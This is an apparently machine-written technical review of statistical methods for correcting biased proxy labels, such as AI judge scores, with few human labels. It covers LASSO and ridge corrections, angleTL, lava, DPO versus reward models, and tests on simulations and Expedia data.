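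Let h be the sum of the entries' absolute values and t the threshold. At most h/t entries can be larger than t, and each adds roughly t² to the squared error after shrinkage, so together they add at most about h·t. An entry below t adds its own square, which is at most t times its absolute value, so these entries also add at most h·t in total. The squared error is therefore at most about 2·h·t, however many entries are non-zero.

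Bastani's proof contains a version of the same idea. One step bounds the error caused by ν, the noise in the proxy coefficients, and that step works for any small vector. We can therefore treat the small entries of the real bias as part of ν and let s count only the large ones. This adds an error of up to five times the sum of the small entries, plus a term for their effect on the predictions.

Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, use soft sparsity as their main assumption. They doubt that exact sparsity is realistic, because it requires the two models to have identical coefficients on most features. Analysts also often rescale each set of labels to a standard variance, which can make equal coefficients unequal.

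Their basic method resembles Bastani's, except that step one also uses a LASSO and pools the true labels with the proxy labels. Let k be the number of features that matter to people at all, meaning the number of non-zero entries in β_true. If h limits the sum of the absolute entries of δ, the squared error is of order

k·log d/(n_true + n_proxy) + min{k·log d/n_true, h·√(log d/n_true), h²}.

The term before the minimum is the error a LASSO would have if all the labels were true ones. The minimum is the error that the bias adds, and each expression in it corresponds to one of the developer's choices. A LASSO on the true labels alone gives k·log d/n_true. Correcting the proxy gives h·√(log d/n_true), which is the h·t of the argument above. Leaving the proxy uncorrected gives h², since the squares of the bias's entries can't sum to more than h². Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound of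 the same order, so no other method could do substantially better over all biases with a given h.

In the worked example, h is 2 when the bias is concentrated in four entries of 0.5 and 14.1 when it is spread over 200 entries of 0.07. With t = 0.33, h·t is 0.65 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. The squared bias is 1 in both cases, so the theory guarantees a useful correction only when the bias is concentrated.

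Li and colleagues extend the result to other measures of size. For q between 0 and 1, let R_q be the sum of |δ_j|^q over all features. The corrected proxy then has an error of order

R_q·(log d/n_true)^(1 − q/2).

At q = 1, this is the previous expression. As q approaches zero, R_q approaches the number of non-zero entries and the formula becomes s·log d/n_true, the usual rate for an exactly sparse bias. Intermediate values of q describe biases whose entries fall off with varying steepness. For q below 1, their estimator penalises the q-th powers instead of the absolute values. This penalty isn't convex, so a search for the minimum can get stuck in a local minimum. The proof also requires the features to have the same covariance matrix in the true and the proxy data.

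Unlike Bastani's theorem, these theorems require β_true itself to be sparse. There is some support for this assumption. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yao and colleagues that an effective reward model on frozen features can use as few as 4.2% to 7.5% of them. But a sparse β_true doesn't by itself favour correcting a proxy. If the true and proxy coefficients each have k non-zero entries, their difference can have up to 2k, so the correction can be harder to estimate than β_true. The proxy is useful only if the two models mostly agree on the features they use.

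### Choosing among proxies, and the evidence for soft sparsity

A developer with several AI judges may not know which of them have a small h. Li and colleagues' full procedure, Trans-Lasso, estimates which judges are closest to the human labels. It sets aside half of the true labels and uses the other half to compare how strongly each feature correlates with the human labels and with each judge's labels. Each judge's score is the sum of its largest squared differences. Trans-Lasso then fits one model without any judge, one with the lowest-scoring judge, one with the two lowest, and so on, and uses the labels it set aside to choose weights for averaging these models. Because the candidates include a LASSO on true labels alone, a bad judge can do little harm. For K judges, the search adds an error of order log K/n_true.

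In one simulation by Li and colleagues, the sources differed from the target in half of the 500 coefficients, with 150 target observations and 20 sources of 100 observations each. The total absolute difference averaged 2, 6 or 12 for the useful sources and 50 for the others. Trans-Lasso's error fell as the number of useful sources rose, even though none of the differences was strictly sparse. When few sources were useful, pooling them all indiscriminately did worse than a LASSO on the target data alone. Li and colleagues also predicted the activity of a gene in brain tissues from 1,079 other genes, using other tissues as proxies. Trans-Lasso's prediction error was on average 17% lower than that of a LASSO on the target tissue alone. This suggests that soft sparsity is a workable assumption for tissues, but it is little evidence about AI judges.

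The general argument for soft sparsity relies more on plausibility than on measurement. In *TransFusion* (2024), He, Sun and colleagues limit the sum of absolute differences because, they argue, real shifts between models typically spread over many features but stay modest in overall size. Their follow-up, *High-dimensional Parameter Transfer With Fused-Regularizer* (2026), repeats the argument and cites two earlier papers for it.

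The argument is reasonable, but a "modest" bias can mean one with a small effect on scores or one with a small sum of absolute values. The spread bias in the worked example has a modest effect on scores, with the same average squared error as four entries of 0.5, but its sum of absolute values is seven times as large. Observing that a judge's scores are usually close to people's shows that the squared bias is small, but the LASSO needs the sum of absolute values to be small.

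TransFusion fits all the models jointly and penalises the absolute differences between each source's coefficients and the target's. It then averages the fitted models and, if necessary, corrects the average with a LASSO on the true labels. He et al. show that this correction can do harm when true labels are scarce. They recommend skipping it when n_true is below about (log d)/h², because the entire bias is then smaller than a single LASSO threshold. With d = 200 features, noise of standard deviation 1 and a total bias of h = 0.1, that limit is about 530 labels, ignoring constant factors. Averaging without a correction works well only if the biases of different sources largely cancel.

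The method in the follow-up paper, TransMission, also covers logistic regression, so it can handle comparisons between answers. It restricts the estimate to coefficients that are compatible with the true labels, which ensures that the error is of no higher order than that of a LASSO on the true labels alone. This is useful protection against a bad proxy, but less useful when the proxy is good and the correction makes it worse. In the worked example, an unpenalised fit to the true labels had twice the error of the uncorrected proxy, so a guarantee to do no worse than that fit would have allowed the correction to double the proxy's error.

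### How the choice of features changes the answer

The 200 small entries may all come from one fault, as in the earlier example of a judge that favours long answers. Suppose length is an evenly weighted combination of the 200 features. If the developer knows this, they need to estimate only one number, how much the judge overrates length. The combination has a bias of 1, and the 400 labels measure it with a standard error of 0.1, so the squared error falls from 1 to 0.1² = 0.01. This is far better than anything in the table, although the data and the bias are the same as in the spread version.

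The developer doesn't need to know the combination exactly. If the developer's guess has a correlation of ρ with the true combination, fitting one coefficient for the guess leaves an error of 1 − ρ², plus 0.01 for noise. A correlation of 0.9 gives an error of 0.20, and even a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.65, slightly better than the best ridge correction. The developer can also fit several guesses at once by ordinary least squares. If the bias is some combination of twenty uncorrelated candidates, such as length, number of headings and politeness, the only remaining error is 0.20 from noise.

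A more cautious developer might add length as an extra feature, keep the original 200, and let the LASSO choose. One coefficient of 1 on length gives the same predictions as 200 coefficients of 0.07 on the original features. The LASSO selects length because the penalty is proportional to 1 for the single coefficient and to 14.1 for the 200. Bastani's compatibility condition still holds, with φ² of about 0.62, even though length is exactly redundant with the other features. The condition doesn't cover swapping length for its 200 components, because the 200 changes sum to far more than three times the change in length. Shrinkage still leaves an error of about 0.12, compared with 0.01 when the developer fits length without a penalty.

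*Transfer learning for high-dimensional Factor-augmented sparse linear model* (2025) handles features that move together by adding common factors, which summarise that movement, to the regression. It measures the remaining differences by their sum of absolute values. This could make a bias sparse if it followed one of the main factors, but a judge's faults needn't follow the directions in which answers vary most.

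Ridge gains nothing from a better set of coordinates, since rotating the features doesn't affect it.

### A sparse reward can become dense in a policy

The choice of features is not always free. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a developer trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy then serves as its own reward model, with the implied reward

r(x, y) = c·log[π(y|x)/π_start(y|x)],

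where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the trained policy, π_start(y|x) is its probability before training, and c is a constant. An answer has a high implied reward if training has made it much more likely.

Shi and colleagues prove that a reward can be sparse for an ordinary reward model but dense for DPO. A reward model scores the finished answer. A policy generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has to make an early token more likely if that token tends to lead to a good ending. How good the ending will be depends on what the starting policy tends to write next. The policy's coefficients for early tokens therefore have to reflect the expected later reward, which can depend on many features even if the reward itself depends on few.

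In their constructed example, each answer has two tokens, a and b. The reward is a sparse function of the features of a, with k non-zero coefficients, plus one feature of the pair. This pair feature depends on b and, through dense coefficients, on a. A reward model can take the pair feature as an input, so it needs only the k sparse coefficients for a. The policy must choose a before b exists, so its coefficients for a are the sparse ones plus the dense ones.

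Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the predicted reward difference between the two answers of each pair. For the reward model, this error falls as k·log d/n, where n is the number of comparisons. For DPO the rate is d/n, and no estimator can improve on it once n is at least of order d², up to logarithms. With d = 4,096 features and k = 40, k·log d is about 333, so DPO would need roughly 12 times as many comparisons as the reward model to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

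Shi and colleagues prove the faster rate for an estimator that searches for the best set of at most k features, which is generally infeasible with thousands of features. For the LASSO, they prove only √(k·log d/n). At n = d², where their lower bound for DPO begins to apply, this rate is about 18 times as large as d/n in the same example. So they haven't proved that a reward model fitted with the LASSO beats DPO. Such a model very likely does beat DPO when the features are not too correlated, because the LASSO usually attains the faster rate under a compatibility condition. The theorems also don't directly extend to answers of three or more tokens, although the forecasting problem remains.

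In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, Shi and colleagues found that the separate reward model did better than DPO's implied reward as the data became scarcer. This held for comparisons of overall quality and for comparisons of safety. The result agrees with the theory, but the experiments did not measure sparsity, so other differences between the two methods could also explain it.

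One lemma in the proof applies directly to proxy correction. It bounds the error of a Bradley–Terry model fitted with a LASSO penalty on the distance between its coefficients and a fixed vector, which is Bastani's second step applied to comparisons. If the true coefficients differ from that vector in s entries, the squared error is at most of order √(s·log d/n_true). The lemma requires no compatibility condition, but it treats the proxy coefficients as exact.

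In the two-token example, a bias that is sparse in the reward model can become dense in the policy. Suppose the judge agrees with people about the first token but ignores the pair feature, which people value. Between a reward model trained on the judge's labels and one trained on people's, δ has a single non-zero entry. Between two policies trained on the same two sets of labels with DPO, the coefficients for the first token differ by the whole dense forecast. If the judge and people disagree only about a few features of the first token, the forecasts are the same and cancel, so the difference stays sparse. A developer who wants to use the LASSO therefore has a reason to correct the reward model before training the policy, especially if the judge's faults concern how answers end.

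## Theory of corrections that do not need a sparse bias

In the 200-feature example with an evenly spread bias, the LASSO removed almost none of the proxy's squared error, while ridge removed a third. A bias that is small overall is enough for ridge. Other corrections assume that the proxy coefficients point in roughly the right direction, that the bias combines a few large entries with many small ones, or that some simple function turns the proxy's answers into the right ones.

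### Ridge towards the proxy

The ridge version of Bastani's second step replaces the sum of absolute differences with a sum of squares:

β̂ = the β that minimises (1/n_true)·‖Y_true − X_true β‖₂² + λ·‖β − β̂_proxy‖₂².

This has an exact solution. Writing X for X_true and I for the identity matrix,

β̂ = β̂_proxy + (XᵀX + n_true·λ·I)⁻¹ Xᵀ(Y_true − X β̂_proxy).

The matrix in brackets is invertible for any positive λ, so the formula works even with 500 labels and 4,096 features.

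Suppose the features are uncorrelated and standardised. Let B be the sum of the squared biases and V = d·σ_true²/n_true the total squared noise in the true-label fit. The best ridge correction moves each coefficient a fraction B/(B + V) of the way from the proxy fit to the true-label fit, leaving a squared error of BV/(B + V). In the earlier example, B is 1 and V is 2, so the error is 0.67. This error is always lower than both B, the error of the uncorrected proxy, and V, the error of the unpenalised fit, however the bias is distributed across features.

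Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, express the gain in labels. They had a problem at Google in mind, where a small panel of consumers came from a probability sample and a potentially much larger panel had volunteered. Their method fits both datasets at once and penalises the difference between the two sets of coefficients. With no penalty it gives two separate fits, and with an infinite penalty it pools the data. In the simplest case, where the aim is to estimate a single mean and the large sample is off by δ, unlimited proxy data and the ideal weight give the same accuracy as

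n_true + σ_true²/δ²

true labels. A biased proxy is therefore worth a fixed number of extra true labels, however many the developer already has. The same arithmetic applies to the 200 features. Their average squared bias is 0.005 and the noise variance is 4, so the proxy is worth 800 labels. That triples a set of 400 human labels but adds only 8% to a set of 10,000.

The ideal weight depends on B, the total size of the bias, which the developer has to estimate. This is fairly easy with many features, even though 400 labels are too few to estimate the bias of any one feature well. The squared distance between the two fits is B + V on average, which is 3 in the example, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the developer knows the noise level, the estimated fraction is usually within 0.06 of the ideal 1/3, and the mistake adds only about 0.01 to the error.

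Chen and colleagues turn this into a theorem, which assumes normal noise, at least 5 coefficients and at least 10 more true labels than coefficients. They average the two fits using weights computed from the data, and this average has a lower expected squared error than the true-label fit for every possible bias. No such estimator exists for a single mean. However, the theorem compares the average with an unpenalised fit, which a developer with few labels would not use.

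### When the proxy does harm

Without a proxy, the sensible choice is ordinary ridge regression on the true labels, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. The best possible error of this method is TV/(T + V), where T is the sum of the squared true coefficients. Ridge towards the proxy does better only if B is less than T, meaning the proxy coefficients are closer to the true ones than zero is. Statisticians call it negative transfer when using a proxy gives a worse result than ignoring it.

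Suppose T is 4 in the example, so that ridge without the proxy has an error of 1.33. A proxy with B = 1 halves this to 0.67, one with B = 4 makes no difference, and one with B = 9 raises it to 1.64. The error can't exceed V, which is 2, because a well-chosen penalty becomes weaker as the bias grows. The proxy with B = 9 does worse than no proxy because using it means giving up the useful shrinkage towards zero.

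Lyu and colleagues found both kinds of transfer with their method, Trans-RR. It uses ridge in both steps and replaces the squared error with a loss that grows only linearly for large errors, so that a few wild labels can't dominate the fit. In the second step it minimises

(1/n_true)·Σ ρ(yᵢ − xᵢ·(β̂_proxy + δ)) + (τ/2)·‖δ‖₂²,

where ρ is the robust loss and τ the strength of the penalty. Their theorem covers the case where the number of features grows in proportion to the number of labels. The error then settles at a value that one can compute, and the proxy affects this value only through the distance between β_true and β̂_proxy. Noise in the proxy fit therefore counts in the same way as bias. The theorem puts no direct restriction on δ, but it does require that neither coefficient vector has a large single entry, which rules out a judge with one very large fault.

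One simulation had 400 features, 400 true observations and 800 proxy observations, with the bias spread evenly over all features. Trans-RR had the lowest error when the bias was small, but it had higher error than ridge on the true data alone once the length of the bias vector (the square root of B) reached about 1. The true coefficients were scaled to length 1, so B is about equal to T at that point.

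Lyu and colleagues also predicted the drug content of pharmaceutical tablets from infrared spectra, using a second spectrometer as the proxy for the first. With 163 wavelengths, 160 true observations and 300 proxy observations, the typical prediction error was 4.7 for Trans-RR, 5.6 for the two-step LASSO and 6.4 for ridge without the proxy. The two instruments presumably differ over broad bands of wavelengths, which suits ridge. But they transformed the spectra to make the predictors uncorrelated. This mixes neighbouring wavelengths and can turn a sparse difference into a dense one, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the LASSO.

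The theory assumes uncorrelated features, which a network's representation doesn't have. Lyu and colleagues also give no rule for deciding from the data whether to use the proxy, and list this as future work.

### Proxies with the wrong scale

The earlier judge with people's tastes but half their random error has coefficients that are all twice their true values. Its bias vector is therefore the same length as the true coefficient vector, and B equals T. Ridge towards this proxy is no better than ridge towards zero, although the judge ranks every pair of answers correctly.

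Gu, Han and Duan (2022), in *Robust angle-based transfer learning in high dimensions*, deal with this by using the direction of the proxy coefficients separately from their length. Their method, angleTL, minimises

(1/n_true)·‖Y_true − X_true β‖₂² + λ·‖β‖₂² − 2η·β̂_proxy·β.

The last term favours coefficients that point in the same direction as the proxy's. Completing the square shows that the two penalties sum to λ·‖β − (η/λ)·β̂_proxy‖₂², up to a constant. So angleTL is ridge regression that shrinks towards a rescaled proxy, with the scale η/λ chosen from the data. Setting η = 0 gives ridge without the proxy, and η = λ gives ridge that shrinks towards the unscaled proxy.

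Instead of sparsity, the theory assumes that each feature's true and proxy coefficients are random draws with mean zero and correlation ρ, and that the two variances and ρ are the same for every feature. After the best rescaling, a noiseless proxy's squared distance from the true coefficients is T·(1 − ρ²) on average. With T = 4 and ρ = 0.9, this distance is 0.76, and the formula from the uncorrelated example gives an error of 0.55, compared with 1.33 without the proxy. For the judge with half the random error, ρ is 1 and the error nearly disappears.

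Gu and colleagues prove that, with the best λ and η, the limiting prediction error is never higher than that of ridge on the true labels alone. This holds because η = 0 is one of the options. The result doesn't guarantee that cross-validation will find good values, but in their simulations with 50 true observations, three-fold cross-validation worked well enough for the advantage to appear. When the proxy coefficients were twice as large as the true ones, ridge towards the unscaled proxy did worse than using no proxy at every correlation they tried, and angleTL did not.

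They also predicted LDL cholesterol for 5,600 participants in a hospital biobank from 5,306 genetic variants and a few clinical facts, using eight models from other datasets as proxies. Ridge towards any one unscaled proxy raised the explained variance by only about 6% relative to ridge without a proxy, while angleTL with a combination of all eight raised it by 109%. Tuning probably explains part of the gap, because the best single proxy achieved a gain of 64% without any correction, and ridge towards it with a large enough penalty would have returned that proxy.

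Zhang and Li (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Ridge Regression with Random Coefficients*, make the same assumption about random coefficients but combine finished fits:

β̂ = w_true·β̂_true + w_proxy·β̂_proxy,

where both fits come from ridge regressions. The weights needn't add up to 1, so they can also correct the scale. Finding the best weights amounts to regressing the unknown true coefficients on the two fits. That sounds impossible, but with many features the answer depends only on the sizes of the two signals, the noise levels, the correlation ρ and the covariance of the features. As ρ goes to zero, so does the weight of the proxy.

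In the settings that Zhang and Li plot, the best weights reduce the error in predicting new outcomes by at most 20%, even at ρ = 0.9. This understates the benefit for a reward model, because a new outcome, such as a single vote, contains noise that no method can predict, and a reward model only needs to get the underlying score right. The error in the coefficients falls by more. Zhang and Li also show that weights chosen to minimise coefficient error also minimise the worst-case prediction error over all new inputs of a given average size, so these weights are safer if the answers to be scored will differ from the labelled ones.

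Zhang and Li's theory treats ρ and the signal sizes as known. Geneticists have established ways to estimate such quantities, and Zhang and Li suggest Bayesian regression for other fields. In predicting HDL cholesterol from 2,000 genetic variants, Trans-Lasso had a slightly lower squared error than their method (0.870 against 0.885). With 5,000 variants, their method had the lower error (0.832 against 0.863), as one would expect if the additional variants each have a weak effect.

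A single scale factor is not always enough. If a judge weights style twice as heavily as people do but weights accuracy correctly, no single factor corrects both. A developer who suspects this could fit one factor for each group of features, which would require estimating a few more numbers.

### A few large biases and many small ones

A judge might overrate length a great deal and also differ slightly from people in hundreds of other respects. The LASSO would miss the small differences, and ridge would correct the large one too weakly. Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao (2015), in *A lava attack on the recovery of sums of dense and sparse signals*, split each coefficient into two parts with different penalties. They apply this to ordinary regression coefficients, but it works equally well for a proxy bias. Write δ = a + b and minimise

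(1/n_true)·‖Y_true − X_true(β̂_proxy + a + b)‖₂² + λ₂·‖a‖₂² + λ₁·‖b‖₁.

The ridge penalty on a is light for many small entries, and the LASSO penalty on b is lighter than ridge for a few large ones. With uncorrelated features, a small estimate z shrinks to z/(1 + λ₂), as in ridge, and a large one moves towards zero by λ₁/2, as in the LASSO. The switch happens at the size where both rules give the same result. With λ₂ = 2 and λ₁ = 0.3, an estimate of 0.06 becomes 0.02 and an estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.35. Ridge with the same λ₂ would have cut 0.5 to 0.17, and the LASSO with the same λ₁ would have set 0.06 to zero.

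The elastic net, a better-known combination of the two penalties, instead applies both to the same coefficient, so it still sets small estimates to exactly zero and shrinks the large ones twice.

Lava does better than ridge or the LASSO when four of the 200 features have a bias of 0.5 and the other 196 have a bias of 0.071, so that the squared biases sum to 2. With the best penalties, ridge and the LASSO both leave an error of about 1.0, and lava leaves about 0.83. The improvement is modest because most of the remaining error comes from the small biases, which lava treats exactly as ridge does.

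Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that lava with its best penalties can never do worse than ridge or the LASSO with theirs, since an infinite λ₁ or λ₂ turns it into one of them. In their simulations, this mostly held when cross-validation chose the penalties, too. Lava is easy to compute because, after a transformation of the data, the sparse part solves an ordinary LASSO problem. But the data determine only the sum a + b, so the estimated b isn't a reliable list of the judge's main faults. If the bias is dense and about as small as the noise in each coefficient, lava amounts to ridge with an extra penalty to tune.

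### Corrupted labels are a different problem

Robust reward learning also uses a LASSO penalty and also assumes sparsity, but the sparsity is in the labels. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, suppose that a few annotators were careless or malicious. They give each comparison i its own offset eᵢ in the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(recorded winner beats recorded loser) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + eᵢ),

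and fit the reward and the offsets together, with a penalty of λ·|eᵢ| on each comparison. An offset stays at zero while the model gives the recorded choice a probability of at least 1 − λ. If the probability falls below that, the offset raises it back to 1 − λ, which limits how strongly one surprising label can pull on the reward.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a squared error bound of order (s + q)/n when s of n labels are corrupted and the reward has q unknown values. As long as s is no larger than q, the corruption doesn't change the rate. But if a fixed 10% of labels are corrupted, s/n stays at 0.1 and the bound doesn't go to zero as n grows.

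This model does not fit a judge that overrates length. The judge's bias is in one feature, but it shifts the odds in every pair whose answers differ in length, so the offsets are dense. Without trusted labels to compare against, the method cannot distinguish a consistent bias toward length from genuine preference. Conversely, a few maliciously flipped labels can shift every coefficient a little, which makes δ dense. The method may still be useful for the 500 human labels, where occasional mistakes do more damage than they would among a million. The robust loss in Trans-RR serves the same purpose for numerical labels.

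### Adapting the proxy's answers

All of these corrections change coefficients. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) instead ask when a small change to a whole proxy policy can turn it into the right one. In their example, advice from a student doctor is plentiful and advice from an experienced doctor is scarce. Two university students in their twenties complain of morning headaches. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor thinks the timing could be a sign of something serious and orders a blood test. The doctors disagree about what to do, but both see the two patients as the same kind of case.

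Zhu and colleagues state four conditions. In each, a policy assigns to every prompt a probability distribution over responses.

- Two prompts get the same distribution from the proxy policy exactly when they get the same distribution from the true policy. The doctors group patients in the same way.
- Every distribution that the true policy uses for some prompt is one that the proxy policy uses for some prompt. The student knows all the right treatments, but may assign them to the wrong patients.
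- A short list of D numbers is enough to encode these distributions, and small changes in the numbers correspond to small changes in the distribution.
- Prompts that get similar distributions from the proxy policy also get similar ones from the true policy. If the student would give two patients nearly the same dose, so would the experienced doctor.

Under these conditions, one can write the two policies as

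π_proxy(x) = decode(encode(x)) and π_true(x) = decode(g(encode(x))).

The function g, called an adapter, turns one list of D numbers into another. A developer can train the encoder and decoder on the proxy labels, freeze them, and use the true labels only to learn g. This allows the bias to be dense in the coefficients and nonlinear, as in "wherever the student would prescribe painkillers for this kind of headache, order a blood test".

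The theorem on the number of labels is less encouraging than the idea. It shows that a number of true labels growing roughly as (1/ε)^D is sufficient, where ε is the permitted error. With D = 2, ε = 0.1 and the problem's constants set to 1, the theorem's formula gives about 2.7 billion. Without proxy labels, D becomes the much larger dimension of a general-purpose encoding of prompts, and the formula gives a vastly larger number. Both numbers are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove that the proxy saves labels, although it makes this very plausible. The theorem also assumes that the proxy labels have determined the encoder and decoder exactly. A linear adapter would have only about D² coefficients, which is far more realistic with 500 labels, but the four conditions don't imply that g is linear.

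Crowd workers with no medical training may not meet these conditions. Zhu and colleagues wouldn't expect them to group patients as a doctor does. If a crowd worker gives the same advice for a headache on waking and a headache in the evening, no function of that advice can recover the difference that matters to the experienced doctor. Zhu and colleagues also don't expect the fourth condition to hold for workers hired through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or for raters who mislead on purpose.

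Taken literally, the first condition is almost always true of language models, since hardly any two prompts get exactly the same distribution of responses. Any real restriction therefore has to come from the fourth condition. If the proxy policy treats the two headaches almost alike and the true policy treats them very differently, g has to magnify a tiny difference into a large one, and the theorem raises the magnification factor to the power D.

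An AI judge may resemble the student doctor on questions of tone and the crowd worker on factual errors that it can't detect. For those errors, coefficient corrections have an advantage over adapters, which receive only what the proxy policy has already encoded. If some feature of the answer reflects the error, ridge or the LASSO can give that feature weight even though the judge gave it none.

### Choosing among corrections with few labels

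The guarantees for angleTL and lava assume the best penalties, but a developer has to choose the penalties using the same few labels, and cross-validation on a small set is noisy. Suppose two reward models pick different winners in 10% of pairs. On 100 held-out human comparisons, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a real advantage of 2 points would often go undetected. Rotating the held-out part through all 500 comparisons reduces the standard error to about 1.4 points. In the spread version of the 200-feature example, if the developer fits the best ridge correction to 300 labels and tests it on the other 100, the uncorrected proxy will look better than the corrected one about 12% of the time.

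Cross-validation also tends to give the proxy too much weight. With five folds, each fit uses only 80% of the true labels, so estimates from those labels are noisier than in the final fit and the proxy seems more useful than it will be. Chen and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with 100 true and 1,000 proxy observations of a single mean. Five-fold cross-validation gave the proxy more weight than leave-one-out did, with lower errors when the bias was near zero and a higher worst-case error. A plug-in rule, which puts the estimated bias and noise directly into the formula for the ideal weight, had the lowest worst-case error of the practical methods. Testing whether the bias is zero, and then either pooling the data or discarding the proxy, performed worst.

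Partial use of a proxy is therefore usually better than a yes-or-no decision. Chen and colleagues chose the penalty with AICc, a criterion that adjusts the fit on the true labels for the effective number of coefficients and needs no held-out data. In regressions with 10 coefficients and no bias, the resulting error was 15 to 24% above that of the ideal penalty, while fitting the true labels alone gave three to five times the ideal error. When the bias was large, the methods differed little. A developer with reason to think the proxy is decent therefore has more to gain than to lose by relying on it heavily.

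With several proxies, the developer can weight each one. *Feature-wise and Sample-wise Adaptive Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives one method for sparse biases and another for dense ones. When each proxy has only a few biased features, the first method penalises those features' differences less, so the estimator corrects them with little shrinkage. When the biases are dense, the second method gives each proxy a single weight, which can range from ignoring the proxy to using it fully. With the best weights, the second method provably improves on a LASSO fitted to the true labels alone. But He and colleagues still measure a dense bias by its sum of absolute values, as the theory of soft sparsity does, and they rely on cross-validation to set the weights.

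Gu and colleagues first combine the proxies into one and then apply angleTL, which can reduce the combination's influence if it is poor. They combine the proxies in one of two ways. The first sets aside some true labels and finds the non-negative weights that best predict them. The second uses no labels. It scales all proxy coefficient vectors to the same length and uses the first principal component to give the most weight to those that agree most with the rest. In simulations with five proxies and 100 true observations, the second method did better because the first had to set aside 30 observations to choose its weights. When all five proxies had a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth, the final result was about as good as ridge regression without any proxy.

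Agreement between proxies is good evidence only if their errors differ, and the theorem behind the label-free weights requires this. AI judges trained on similar data may well share errors. A shared bias toward length would remain in the weighted combination, as it does in a trimmed mean, and the judges closest to the consensus would get the most weight. The angleTL step can then shrink the whole combined proxy, but it has no separate penalty for length.

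## Simulations, hotel clicks and hospital records

The theory leaves open how often a real bias is sparse and how much a LASSO correction loses when it isn't. Bastani tested the two-step estimator on simulated data with sparse and non-sparse biases, and on records of hotel bookings and hospital patients. Later papers on transfer regression added simulations and a few more datasets. None of these tests involves a language model.

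### A sparse and a dense bias in simulation

Bastani simulated 1,000 proxy labels and 150 true labels on 100 features. All the true coefficients were 1, and the noise in both kinds of label had a standard deviation of 1. In the sparse case, each feature had a 10% chance of a bias of 0.1, so about ten features were biased. In the dense case, all 100 biases came from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.15, so a typical bias was about 0.4 in either direction. The comparison included separate fits to the proxy and true labels, the average of those two fits, a single fit to all the labels with extra weight on the true ones, and an oracle that corrects the proxy fit using the actual bias. Bastani measured the squared error in predicting 1,000 new labels and averaged it over 100 trials.

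Apart from the oracle, the two-step estimator had the lowest error in both cases. With the sparse bias, it came very close to the oracle using 1,000 proxy labels, although the theorem's condition, s²d² ignoring constants, would require a million. With the dense bias, it beat the weighted fit only slightly, and its error was still far above the oracle's.

The dense bias is also much larger than the sparse one, with squared biases summing to about 15 rather than 0.1, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the bias out.

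The features are a bigger problem. To get their covariance matrix, Bastani filled a d × d matrix A with random numbers between 0 and 1, multiplied it by its transpose and divided the result by its trace, the sum of the diagonal. A random number between 0 and 1 has mean 1/2 and mean square 1/3. Each diagonal entry of AAᵀ is a sum of d squares and averages d/3, while each entry off the diagonal is a sum of d products of independent numbers and averages d/4. The trace is about d²/3, so dividing by it gives

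Σ ≈ (1/d)·[(3/4)·J + (1/4)·I],

where every entry of J is 1. Any two features therefore have a correlation of about 0.75. The evenly weighted combination of all features has a variance of 3/4 + 1/(4d), or 0.7525 for d = 100, out of a total of 1. About three quarters of the variance lies in this one direction, and the other 99 directions have 0.0025 each on average.

An uncorrected bias δ adds δᵀΣδ to the squared prediction error, which is approximately

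(3/(4d))·(sum of the biases)² + (1/(4d))·(sum of the squared biases).

For ten biases of 0.1, the damage is 0.0075 + 0.00025. About 97% of it depends only on the sum of the biases, so a method that gets the sum right can predict almost perfectly even if it assigns the correction to the wrong features. The LASSO probably did assign much of the correction to the wrong features, because even with the features rescaled to a variance of 1, each coefficient in a fit to 150 true labels has a standard error of at least 0.16, which is larger than the biases. The simulation therefore can't show that the LASSO finds the biased features.

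The recipe as written also makes the sparse bias almost harmless, since the bias adds 0.008 to the error, compared with 1 from noise. Either the features in the actual runs were larger than the description implies, or the uncorrected proxy was already close to the oracle.

The dense bias adds about 0.15 on average, and three quarters of that also depends on the sum. Ridge towards the proxy, which Bastani did not include, should work well here because it corrects most in the directions where the features vary most, and 150 labels are plenty to estimate the one dominant direction. If the proxy coefficients are exact, the best ridge penalty reduces the 0.15 to about 0.04, while the best average of the two fits leaves 0.14. No other correction could do better than ridge on average, because the biases are independent normal draws with equal variance. The gap that the two-step estimator left in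 the dense case is therefore weak evidence of how well a developer could do with a different penalty.

Bastani also had more true labels than features, unlike a developer with 500 labels and 4,096 features. In an additional run with 200 features, 150 true labels and 2,000 proxy labels, the two-step estimator's lead over the simple methods was much larger. A dense version of that run would have been more relevant to a reward model, but Bastani doesn't report one.

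Part of the lead over averaging may come from tuning. Bastani held out 30% of the true labels to choose the weights and penalties, which left 105 labels for 100 features in the main simulation. A fit to 105 labels has an expected excess error of about 25 times the noise variance, compared with 2 times for a fit to all 150. Weights chosen using the smaller fit would have given the true labels too little influence.

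### Clicks and bookings on Expedia

The hotel data come from a 2013 competition that used Expedia search results. Bastani kept only searches in which Expedia had shown hotels in random order, since people click more on whatever is at the top. After cleaning, about 2.2 million impressions remained, each a single hotel shown to a single user, with 15 features such as price, star rating, review score, length of stay and number of children. Clicks were the proxy labels and bookings were the true labels.

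With this much data, Bastani could fit a separate logistic regression to each outcome and take the difference between the coefficients. Nearly all were about the same, but a high price discouraged bookings far more than clicks. This is the most direct evidence for a sparse bias among these studies, because Bastani measured δ without a LASSO, which would have favoured a sparse answer.

To imitate a shortage of true labels, Bastani then drew 100 random subsamples of 10,000 impressions and held out half of each for testing. The measure was AUC, the probability that a hotel the user booked gets a higher score than one the user didn't. The two-step estimator did best, closing half the gap between the weighted fit, which was the best simple method, and an oracle trained on all the data outside the test set. It identified price as a source of bias in roughly 70% of the subsamples.

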